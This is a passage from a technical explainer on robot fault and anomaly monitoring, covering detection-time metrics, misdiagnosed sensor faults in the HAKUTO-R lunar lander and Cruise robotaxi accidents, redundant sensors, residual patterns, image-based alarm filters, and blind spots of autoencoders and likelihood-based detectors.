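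Detection time is the easiest measure to game, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run detects every failure with no delay. To prevent this, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (June 2026) ranks detection time only among methods that detect at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm in at least 40% of successful runs. It measures the time of the first alarm as a share of the longest run, averaged over the failures that the monitor detected.

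The table shows why the rule is needed. In these simulated tests, a robot arm did household tasks with changed camera views, and the thresholds aimed at a false alarm rate of 10%:

| Anomaly score | Failures detected | False alarms, per successful run | Time of alarm | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations, error of an imitating network | 100% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
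| Unfamiliar observations, Xu and colleagues' score | 99% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement between successive plans (STAC) | 72% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement between two trained policies | 90% | 46% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of the plans | 73% | 26% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The fastest method would have stopped 78% of the successful runs. The 40% rule excludes it and the next fastest, leaving STAC in first place. The rule is lenient, since a method that stops 59% of successful runs still qualifies. In the tests on a real arm, the imitating network passed 39.8% of successful runs, just missing the cutoff.

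The last column combines speed and accuracy in one number:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(1-d_n) + P\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of failed runs, the sum covers the failures that the monitor detected, $d_n$ is the time of each alarm, and $P$ is the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm at once gets 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm, so neither benefits. But the measure still gives its highest mark here, 0.58, to a method that would stop two thirds of successful runs, because early alarms make up for many of the false ones. An engineer choosing a monitor should look at the three original numbers.

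The average alarm time covers only detected failures, so it can also look good when the monitor catches only the obvious ones. In the study's block-pushing task, the imitating network had an average alarm time of 0.00 but detected only 15% of failures.

Comparing scores from different moments can also inflate results. A monitor that only counted the seconds since the start of a run would score every moment after a fault began higher than every moment before it, earning a perfect AUROC of 1 without using a sensor. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids this by comparing each score with those of normal runs at the same time step, which would reduce that monitor's AUROC to 0.5. It reports this AUROC separately from the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold and the detection delay. In its tests with a simulated lunar lander, several of the eight monitors detected corrupted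 readings well, but delayed readings and changes in how the lander responded to commands remained difficult to detect even with the fairer comparison.

### Naming the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, RAPT can also suggest a cause. It first calculates how much each channel contributed to the score at each recent moment. A sudden shock shows up as a short burst of contributions just before the alarm, while gradual deterioration spreads them over a longer period. A language model receives these contributions, the recent joint movements and the commands to the robot, and picks the most likely cause from a list of 21.

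Munn and colleagues tested this on 16 real failures. The first suggestion was correct in 12 cases (75%), and in 14 when the language model also received a camera image. With the image, the correct cause was always among the top three suggestions. Random guessing would be right about once in 21 tries, so the map clearly contains useful information. But the test included only failures that RAPT had already detected, and with just 16 cases, the true accuracy without an image could be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The researchers found that closely related physical causes remain hard to tell apart, and they recommend using the method to help a person investigate the failure.

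### Limits

The researchers describe their real-world results as indicative. They tested one type of humanoid for short periods, with a limited range of anomalies, so the results don't cover wear over months. They also note that their calibration is deliberately simple and does not model the distribution of normal scores in each channel, so RAPT may miss subtle anomalies that a more detailed model would catch. They want to improve detection at even lower false alarm rates, which seems the right priority given the base rate calculation.

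RAPT also does not estimate how dangerous an anomaly is. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does so for the same robot. It estimates whether a separate balancing program could still bring the G1 to a stable standstill within three seconds, and it treats states too unfamiliar to judge as unrecoverable. Such a monitor can ignore a familiar stumble from which the robot will easily recover. However, it may not raise an alarm for a worn joint that does not yet threaten the robot's balance. A monitor that looks for deviations from normal has a chance of finding that kind of early fault.

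## Telling a bad sensor from a changed world

A residual shows that a reading and a prediction disagree, but it does not show why. In the worn shoulder joint example, dirt in the gearbox caused a residual of 0.8 A. With the arm 60 degrees below horizontal, several other causes would produce the same number:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | The current sensor reads 0.8 A too high | Ignore the sensor and replace it |
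| Damaged body | Dirt in the gearbox adds 8 Nm of friction | Clean the gearbox |
| Changed environment | The box weighs 7 kg instead of 5 kg | Check the box |
| Wrong model | Someone fitted a heavier gripper and did not enter its weight | Correct the model |

The anomaly score is 8 in every row. Ignoring the sensor is right in the first case but dangerous in the second, where the sensor is the only part of the system that reveals the fault. In two accidents in 2023, software misclassified correct readings as a sensor fault.

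### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023 (Japan time), an uncrewed lander built by the Tokyo company ispace began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon. Its software kept a running estimate of the altitude and corrected it with readings from a laser rangefinder. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that a filter rejected any reading too far from the estimate. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

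On its way to the landing site, a private Japanese moon lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. Its rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in distance to the ground, but a filter classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander instead relied on a calculation of where it should have been by that point in the mission, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*.

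At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km takes about 80 seconds and ends in an impact at roughly 130 m/s.

The cliff accounts for only 3 km of the 5 km error. An altitude estimate accumulates errors when no sensor corrects it, which could explain some of the rest.

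A filter like this does not recover by itself. Suppose the estimate is 10 km and the filter rejects readings more than 1 km away from it. Beyond the rim, the rangefinder reads 13 km, so the filter rejects the reading and leaves the estimate uncorrected. When the estimate has fallen to 9 km, the rangefinder reads 12 km. The gap is still 3 km, so the filter rejects this reading too, and the sensor appears broken even though its readings are correct.

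A broken rangefinder often sticks at one value or jumps around, but in this example the rejected readings fall exactly as fast as the estimate, so the gap between them stays constant. That fits a change in ground level at least as well as a fault. A sensor with a constant error would produce the same pattern, but the steady gap is still a good reason for the software to reconsider the rejection.

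ispace names a late change of landing site as a major contributing factor. The company changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Deccan Herald reports that the company chose Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide, as a more interesting destination.

The change of route made terrain, rather than a sensor fault, the most likely explanation for a sudden jump. Suppose one landing in 1,000 has a rangefinder fault that adds 3 km to the reading. Over flat ground, a 3 km jump almost certainly means a fault. But every landing on a route over the rim has such a jump, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the sensor is working. The filter's rule may have been sensible for the old route, but nobody had revised it for the new one.

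### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's lane. Cruise (2024) published two investigation reports in one document, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined them into a single timeline, which counts from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian:

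| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.3 s | The taxi's software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering because something is blocking the road |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
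| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins, and traction control reacts |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Abnormal wheel motion puts the taxi into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The software made two wrong diagnoses. The first was that the taxi had been in a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors used to locate the impact could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact. After a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from recognising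 this. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 vehicles, states that an updated version would have kept the taxi stationary.

The taxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a second wrong diagnosis. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that a diagnostic "indicated there was a failed wheel speed sensor". The left rear wheel was on top of the pedestrian's leg and turned at a different speed from the others. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure that could have contributed to the accident, so the sensor was evidently measuring the wheel's motion correctly. The taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop, so the false alarm probably saved the pedestrian from much worse injuries.

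The two reports differ in some details. Exponent attributes the degraded mode to an accumulated difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the others, and does not mention a failed sensor. The accounts are compatible if the diagnostic measured that difference and labelled it a sensor failure. Quinn Emanuel also describes the left rear wheel as spinning on the leg, while Koopman's timeline has the left front wheel spinning at 3.8 seconds. The taxi was based on the Chevrolet Bolt, which has front-wheel drive, so it seems more likely that a front wheel spun while the leg held back the rear one. Exponent's summary describes an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the report elsewhere defines this mode as slowing down gradually, which fits the three seconds the taxi took.

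Both machines attributed correct readings to a faulty sensor, but the lander's software discarded the readings and carried on, while the taxi stopped. If the taxi had discarded the readings from the left rear wheel and relied on the other three, it could have kept going. Ranking the fault as less severe might have had the same effect, since a taxi continues driving in two mild modes of Cruise's five degraded modes.

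Engineers set the limits for both monitors in advance, rather than having the monitors learn them from nominal data. They decided how far an altitude reading could be from the estimate and how closely the wheels' rotation should agree. A learned model has the same problem, because it changes only how the monitor gets its expected value. An autoencoder trained on simulated descents over flat ground would also have had a large error at the crater rim, and that error would not have shown whether the ground or the sensor was the cause. The mistake might even be harder to find in advance, because the assumption of flat ground would be in the network's weights instead of a written rule.

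### Comparing redundant sensors

The monitor needs more evidence to tell a bad sensor from a changed world. RAPT uses a language model to suggest a cause from the readings leading up to the alarm. Engineers can also design the sensors and checks so that different causes produce different patterns.

The simplest way to tell a faulty sensor from a real change is to measure the same thing with several sensors. If two thermometers on a motor read 60 °C and 75 °C, at least one is wrong, but the robot can't tell which from those readings alone. If a third reads 61 °C, the one reading 75 °C is probably faulty. If all three read 75 °C, the motor is probably hot.

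Comparing sensors to find the faulty one requires three that fail independently. If each of three thermometers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail in about three of every million shifts. But if the thermometers share a power supply that disturbs all of them once in 10,000 shifts, the supply will cause joint failures about 33 times as often as coincidence does.

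Sensors that share a cause of error can also outvote a correct one. Suppose two of the three thermometers send their voltages to the same converter, which digitizes them by comparing them with a reference voltage. If the reference drops by 20%, a voltage that stands for 60 °C produces a reading of 60/0.8 = 75 °C. Both thermometers read 75 °C, and the monitor flags the third, which correctly reads 60 °C. Sensors of different types, with separate wiring and power supplies, are less likely to fail together.

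The sensors also have to measure the same thing. The taxi's four wheel speed sensors each measured a different wheel, so comparing them could show that something was unusual at the left rear, but not whether the sensor or the wheel was responsible. A second sensor on the left rear wheel would have agreed with the first, making a sensor failure unlikely.

The lander's filter compared the laser altimeter's reading with a single estimate of altitude, so a disagreement could not show which was wrong. The designers had set the filter to favour the estimate. A radar altimeter would have provided a third value, which over the crater would have agreed with the laser's.

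### Residuals that ignore some causes

Engineers can also calculate several residuals, each of which ignores certain causes. Suppose the shoulder joint has a torque sensor between the gearbox and the arm. The monitor now has three values for the torque: one from the motor current, one from the torque sensor, and one that the model predicts from the joint angle and the load. That gives three residuals. The table shows them in newton-metres, rounded, as the arm slowly lifts the box through 60 degrees below horizontal:

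| Cause | Current minus prediction | Torque sensor minus prediction | Current minus torque sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensor reads 0.8 A too high | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Dirt in the gearbox | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Torque sensor reads 8 Nm too high | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Box is 2 kg too heavy | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Angle sensor reads 67° instead of 60° | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The weight of the box does not affect the last residual, because a heavier box raises the motor torque and the measured torque equally. The middle residual is unaffected by friction in the gearbox, because the motor overcomes that friction before the torque reaches the sensor. A monitor can narrow five possible causes to one or two by looking up the pattern of residuals in the table.

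Ideally, each residual would react to one cause only. To build one, engineers look for a combination of signals in which all the other causes cancel out. In the earlier example with two motors, a heavier box raised the shoulder current by 0.4 A for every 0.2 A in the elbow. The residual

$$r = i_{\text{shoulder}} - 2\,i_{\text{elbow}}$$

is therefore zero for a box of any weight. For the suspicious pair of 6.6 A and 2.7 A, it is 1.2 A.

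With only two signals, engineers can cancel the effect of the box's weight but not that of a second cause. With $n$ signals, they can generally cancel at most $n-1$ causes that affect the signals in different ways. Making each residual react to only one of five causes means cancelling the other four, which takes at least five signals. Engineers often have too few signals for this, so they have to identify the cause from the pattern of residuals that react.

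The pattern can be misleading if two faults occur together. Suppose there is dirt in the gearbox and the torque sensor also reads 8 Nm too high. The three residuals are then 8, 8 and 0, the same as if the box were too heavy. Thresholds can also distort the pattern. If the torque sensor is noisy and its residual needs a threshold of 10 Nm, a heavy box triggers only the first residual, and that pattern is not in the table. The method also depends on an accurate model, because any error in the prediction appears in the first two residuals and looks like a heavier or lighter box.

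### Checking one sensor against physics

If there is no spare sensor, engineers can sometimes calculate the same quantity from other measurements. For example, they can calculate the temperature of a motor's copper winding from its resistance, which is the voltage divided by the current and rises by about 0.39% per degree. If the resistance is 15.6% higher than at 20 °C, the winding is at about 60 °C, so a thermometer on it that reads 90 °C is probably faulty.

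Errors in the inputs carry over to the calculated value. If the current sensor reads 5% too high, the calculated resistance is too low and the calculated temperature is 46 °C instead of 60 °C. The monitor may then flag the thermometer for the 14-degree disagreement, even though the thermometer's reading is correct. If the monitor also used the current sensor to check the joint torque, it would find a second anomaly there, which would point to the current sensor as the cause of both.

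A robot can estimate how far it has moved by integrating its acceleration twice, but the estimate is reliable only for a short time. A constant error $b$ in the acceleration produces a position error of $\frac{1}{2}bt^2$, so an error of 0.01 m/s² grows to 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Comparing another sensor with this estimate is therefore a good way to detect a sudden jump in that sensor, but a poor way to decide which of two slowly diverging values is right.

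The lander could not have suddenly risen 3 km at the crater rim, and its accelerometers could have confirmed this. But the rangefinder measures the distance to the ground, which also depends on the terrain, so the jump in its reading could have come from either a faulty sensor or lower ground. A map of the heights along the route would have predicted the jump and made a sensor fault unlikely.

### Test movements

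A robot can also move in a way that makes different causes produce different readings. In the shoulder example, dirt in the gearbox and a faulty current sensor have the same pattern of residuals. Friction opposes motion in either direction, so it reverses when the arm does, while a constant sensor error stays the same. The robot can raise the arm slowly through the position, lower it again, and finally let it hang straight down with the motor off:

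| Cause | Residual while rising | Residual while falling | Residual with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensor reads 0.8 A too high | +0.8 A | +0.8 A | +0.8 A |
| Dirt in the gearbox | +0.8 A | −0.8 A | 0 A |
| Box is 2 kg too heavy | +0.8 A | +0.8 A | 0 A |

The test distinguishes all three causes without extra sensors. It works best for lasting faults, because an intermittent one, such as a loose connection, may not show up during the test.

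A lander could use a similar test to check whether it has landed. Its accelerometers read 1.62 m/s², equal to lunar gravity, both when it stands on the ground and when it descends at a steady speed with its engine carrying its weight. If the engine's thrust drops by 10%, the reading falls to about 1.46 in flight but stays at 1.62 on the ground, because the legs take the extra load. A one-second test would lower a flying lander only about 8 cm more than planned.

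Test movements need time, space and some confidence that moving is safe. They would have been wrong in the Cruise accident, because a pedestrian was underneath the taxi and any movement to check a wheel sensor could have injured her further. Other sensors could have provided evidence while the taxi stayed still. Exponent notes that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible in the left side camera from the collision until the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the impact.

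### Filtering out harmless novelty

An anomaly can also be real and harmless. A person walks past in the background, or someone leaves a few extra screws on the table. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) describe FIDeL, a monitor that tries to recognise such cases and let the robot continue. It works from camera images and learns from successful demonstrations, usually no more than a few dozen:

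1. A ready-made neural network divides each demonstration image into patches and describes every patch with a list of numbers. FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of these numbers for each patch at each moment of the task.
2. While the robot works, FIDeL compares the current image with every stored moment. It looks for the cheapest way to match the patches of one image with those of the other, a calculation called optimal transport. The anomaly score is the cost of the best match over all the moments, so a slow run doesn't look anomalous merely because it is late.
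3. The threshold is a conformal band that varies with the moment and the patch. FIDeL flags an image if the share of patches above their limits exceeds a percentage that the user chooses.
4. A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images in words, then receives a description of the task, the matching demonstration image, the current image and a map of the suspicious patches. It identifies what has changed and classifies the change as a failure or as harmless.

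The researchers tested FIDeL on BotFails, a new collection of recordings in which people operated a robot remotely. It covers six household and four industrial tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. They also tested it on an arm that soldered under the control of a learned policy. These are the AUROCs for detecting anomalies of any kind, before the language model is involved:

| Anomaly score | BotFails | Soldering |
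|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Xu and colleagues' score | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement between successive plans (STAC) | – | 0.54 |

FIDeL had the best score on both, but 0.71 is modest, and the autoencoder did no better than guessing on BotFails.

Without the language model, FIDeL flagged many harmless changes. Counting these as normal lowered the share of normal images it passed in the soldering task by 23 percentage points. With the language model, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of everything else. These rates are per observation, so the monitor would have to combine the results of many images before stopping the robot.

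A filter that runs only after an alarm can remove alarms but not add them, so it cannot raise the detection rate. It lowers the rate whenever it classifies a real failure as harmless. In a soldering run that Rolland and colleagues show in detail, their filter removed many false alarms but also caused the monitor to miss a small number of failures.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. The low threshold in the earlier cost example had a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, with one anomalous episode in 1,000. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones. Over 1,000 episodes, it prevents about 40 false stops, saving \$800 at \$20 each, but adds an average of 0.095 misses. The filter saves money overall if a miss costs less than about \$8,400. If a miss costs \$50,000, the added misses cost \$4,750 on average, which exceeds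 the \$800 saved.

A vision-language model can recognise a dropped soldering iron or a spilled cup, but a worn gearbox or a drifting current sensor usually looks normal in a photograph. If engineers used the same filter on motor-current alarms, it could easily discard the faults those alarms are best at finding. An image-only filter should probably not cancel alarms about faults that don't show up in images.

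FIDeL's detector and filter use the same camera, so a bad image can mislead both. The researchers also report that the language model takes a lot of computation, so frequent alarms slow the system down. They add that FIDeL can miss errors of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because it matches each image to the most similar moment in the task.

### Combining force and vision

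*Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* instead uses a camera model that runs all the time and can raise an alarm by itself. The paper distinguishes anomalies that come from the robot, such as a hardware defect, from those that come from its surroundings, such as a person pushing it, and argues that no single detector handles both well.

One detector learns which contact forces normally go with each position of the robot's hand. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the actual and the expected force and divides it by the largest distance in the relevant part of the training data. The result, $\varepsilon$, indicates an anomaly if it is above 1. The detector's confidence is

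$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha|\varepsilon-1|}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that engineers choose. The confidence is 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1 and approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ moves away from it.

The other detector is a vision-language model that receives a camera image and the name of the current action. It classifies the scene as ready for the action, showing its result, or neither. The monitor compares this classification with the robot's progress. For example, an empty glass is normal at the start of pouring but an anomaly at the end. The output of the detector with the higher confidence then determines whether an alarm is raised.

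In the first test, a robot had to lock a special gripper onto a box. In the second, it poured juice into a glass. Accuracy is the share of moments that the monitor classified correctly:

| Detector | Box: accuracy | Box: delay | Juice: accuracy | Juice: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force and position | 88.8% | 1.20 s | 84.5% | −0.4 s |
| Camera | 79.8% | 1.23 s | 75.8% | 0.4 s |
| Combined | 88.1% | 0.47 s | 88.7% | −0.3 s |

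A negative delay means the alarm came before the spill was visible, because the robot had already tilted the bottle outside the usual area. Combining the detectors cut the delay in the box task by more than 60% because each was faster at different anomalies. The force detector reacted first when a defect jammed the gripper's slides, but the camera was faster when the gripper missed the box, because the force stayed normal until the expected contact failed to happen. Only the camera detected juice dripping down the side of the bottle.

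The force detector needed only six successful runs of the box task. The camera model also needed examples of failure, and for the same task it learned from 107 successful and 71 unsuccessful actions.

Letting the more confident detector decide is risky when a sensor is broken. The force detector's confidence depends on how far the reading is from normal, and a broken force sensor can give readings that are very far from normal. With $\alpha = 5$ and a reading three times the normal limit, the confidence is 0.99995, which the camera model will almost never exceed. The monitor can also miss a real but moderate force anomaly. With $\varepsilon = 1.4$, the force detector's confidence is 0.88, so the monitor raises no alarm if the camera model is 95% confident that the scene looks normal.

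Keeping only the winner's answer also discards information about the cause. If the force is abnormal and the scene looks normal, the possible causes include a jammed part, a push and a faulty force sensor. If the scene is abnormal and the force is normal, a spill or a misplaced object is more likely. A monitor that kept both answers could use them to narrow down the cause, like the patterns of residuals in the shoulder joint, and could raise an alarm even when the camera shows nothing wrong.

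## Faults the monitor cannot see

In the lander and taxi accidents, the monitors reacted, but the software then misdiagnosed the cause. A monitor can also fail to react at all, even when it is running properly with a sensible threshold, because some real faults leave the anomaly score low.

### A sensor stuck at a plausible value

A sensor that keeps repeating its last good reading is harder to catch than one that returns an impossible value, because the repeated reading was normal a moment ago. Suppose the shoulder's current sensor freezes at 3.5 A while the arm holds the box 60 degrees below horizontal. The model also predicts 3.5 A, so the residual is zero. The residual reaches the alarm threshold of 0.4 A only after the arm has moved about 4 degrees.

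A stuck angle sensor is more disruptive because the controller uses its readings to move the arm. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) simulates an arm whose shoulder sensor reports −1.5 radians in every position. The arm moves inaccurately and reaches its targets late.

Cameras can freeze too. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze or blacked out one camera of simulated arms controlled by two large learned policies. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands for the first 20 steps, about one second, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79 they were unrelated to the correct ones, and the arms completed at most 3.6% of their tasks. With one policy, freezing the wrist camera pushed a joint past its speed limit in 82% of runs, compared with 3.3% for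 black images. The study did not test monitors, but a monitor that scores each image separately would probably flag a black image at once and accept a frozen one, because the frozen image is a genuine image from a normal run.

The usual remedy is to check for too little variation. The monitor takes the difference between the highest and lowest readings in a short window and raises an alarm if it is below a minimum. If the current sensor has noise of 0.1 A, 25 readings from a healthy sensor typically span about 0.4 A and almost never less than 0.1 A. Readings from a frozen sensor span zero. This check works only if the sensor's resolution is fine enough to register its own noise. If the sensor reports current only in steps of 0.6 A, a healthy one on a motionless arm can give 25 identical readings 93% of the time.

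A sensor's reading can be flat because the quantity it measures isn't changing, like the altitude of an aircraft in level flight. Khalastchi, Kalech and Rokach (2013), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Autonomous Systems*, therefore treat a flat reading only as suspicious. Their method compares it with readings from other sensors that recently rose and fell with it. For example, if an altimeter's reading is flat and the GPS altitude is also constant, the altimeter is probably fine, but if the GPS altitude is climbing, the method reports a fault.

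A thermometer that has come off its motor passes the variation check because it now measures the air temperature, which also varies. To catch the fault, the robot must compare the readings with the motor's load or with a second thermometer.

### A controller that makes up for the fault

The controller can keep a weakening motor from showing up in the angle sensor's readings, as it did with the dirt in the shoulder's gearbox. Suppose the magnets in the shoulder motor weaken, so that each ampere produces 8 Nm instead of 10. To hold the arm horizontal, the motor then draws 8.8 A instead of 7.1 A and produces 56% more heat, but the joint angle stays the same. If the motor can draw up to 12 A, it can lose 41% of its strength before the arm sags.

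A monitor that checks only position will miss a fault that the controller offsets with extra current. Comparing commanded current with measured current doesn't help either, because the controller commanded the extra current. The monitor has to compare the measured current with the current that the movement should need. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for jams, where torque rises but the joint hardly moves. It adds that the stage of the task matters, since resistance is normal while a robot tightens a cap but may indicate a fault before the threads engage.

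Some controllers compensate for faults on purpose. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given H2/H∞ Performance* (2024) designs feedback that meets a performance target with actuators in the worst condition possible. The drone controller in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) estimates the error in each sensor and subtracts it:

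$$\text{corrected reading} = \text{reading} - \text{estimated fault}.$$

If an altitude sensor reads 0.5 m too high and the drone estimates this error accurately, the corrected altitude is right and the drone flies normally. A monitor that receives only corrected readings cannot detect the fault. The estimated error is the best evidence of the fault, so engineers should record it and set a threshold for it. For the same reason, they should monitor a motor's current and temperature as well as the movement it produces.

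### Faults recorded as normal

A joint that is already worn when engineers record the nominal data will look normal to the monitor, and such wear can be large. The robot football team B-Human measured the play in its humanoids' joints, which is how far a joint can move while its motor holds still. B-Human's *Sensor Analysis* reports that one worn robot had about 5 degrees of play in a knee and 4 degrees in an ankle, while the same joints in a new robot have at most 0.3 degrees.

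If engineers trained a monitor on recordings from a worn robot and used it on other robots, the same wear on those robots would cause no alarm. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies in their training data.

Faults in the calibration data can also raise the threshold. With 19 calibration episodes and a target false alarm rate of 5%, a single faulty episode can set the conformal threshold, and a later episode with the same fault then has only a 50% chance of exceeding it. With 59 episodes and the same target, the threshold is the third-highest score, so one or two faulty episodes cannot set it by themselves. The larger set protects against an occasional fault during recording but not against a worn joint, which affects every episode.

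To find a lasting fault, engineers need a standard from outside the recordings. In B-Human's test, somebody wiggles the joint by hand while the motor holds it, and the software subtracts the lowest measured angle from the highest. Engineers can compare this difference with a new robot's before they record anything. Comparing several robots of the same type also helps, unless they all have the same wear.

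### Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies

The small autoencoder for two motor currents perfectly reconstructed the currents caused by a box far too heavy for the job. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder has this weakness. It reconstructs any reading that continues a normal pattern in a straight line, no matter how far the reading is from the training data. Many nonlinear networks behave similarly because their neurons switch on or off depending on the input. Far from the training data, no more neurons switch, so the network becomes linear there.

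In one experiment, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They found an artificial image that resembled none of the three, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. Whether a network had such a blind spot depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and in some cases the blind spot disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. An engineer with only normal data can't easily tell whether a particular network has one.

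An anomaly can be easier to reconstruct than a normal reading, as with the wrong sandpaper in the polishing task. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. The AUROC was 0.133, so a blurred image usually scored as more normal than a sharp one. Under the strongest blur, the squared error was about a ninth of that on sharp images. The network reproduced smooth areas well and fine detail badly, and blurring removes that detail. A robot that used this score to check its camera would get lower anomaly scores as its lens fogged up.

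Their remedy changes the training. They distort a nominal input $s$ into $\tilde{s}$, and the network turns $\tilde{s}$ into a reconstruction $\hat{s}$. Training then minimises

$$d(\hat{s},s) + \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde{s},s) - d(\hat{s},\tilde{s})\bigr),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to discourage copying. If the distortion has size 3 and $\alpha$ is 1, a network that returns the distorted input unchanged gets a penalty of 6, and one that restores the original gets zero. Ordinary training on reconstructions of undistorted inputs continues alongside. With this method, a much smaller autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.889 on blur, compared with 0.568 without it. It also reached 0.946 on rain, which was not among the training distortions. Those results are for photographs, and for motor currents engineers would have to choose distortions that resemble plausible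 faults.

A less demanding partial remedy is to check the middle layer too. In the two-current example, the middle layer's single number is normally within 3 of zero, but the overweight box raises it to 6, so a limit on that number catches the box. Bouman and Heskes warn that distances in the middle layer can miss some anomalies, which produce ordinary values there. Autoencoders are still useful, as *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* showed with damaged legs.

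### High likelihood for unfamiliar readings

RAPT and the feeding robot's monitor score readings by how improbable they are under a model of normal operation. This method can fail badly, although it seems safer than using reconstruction error. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the failure. They trained a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of its training data, on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers.

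The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model gave a typical house number a probability density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical image of the kind it had learned. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

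Unfamiliar data can have a high likelihood under the monitor's model. For example, a robot might have 96 independent Gaussian channels, as many as RAPT's walking data have. If each reading is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the squares of the 96 readings on a healthy robot add up to about 96, give or take 14. If a broken cable cuts off all the channels and the software replaces each missing reading with that channel's average, the sum falls to zero. These readings are the most probable single set under the model, so they get the lowest possible anomaly score. Yet a healthy robot would practically never produce them, because some of its channels are always away from their averages.

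The remedy in this example is a second threshold for scores that are too low, say below 40. The same group proposed a more general version in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), which checks whether the likelihood is typical of normal data instead of just high. This check caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), other researchers traced the problem to simpler images getting higher likelihoods, and corrected the score with an estimate of each image's complexity. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, instead combine the likelihood with an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the data can vary near that input.

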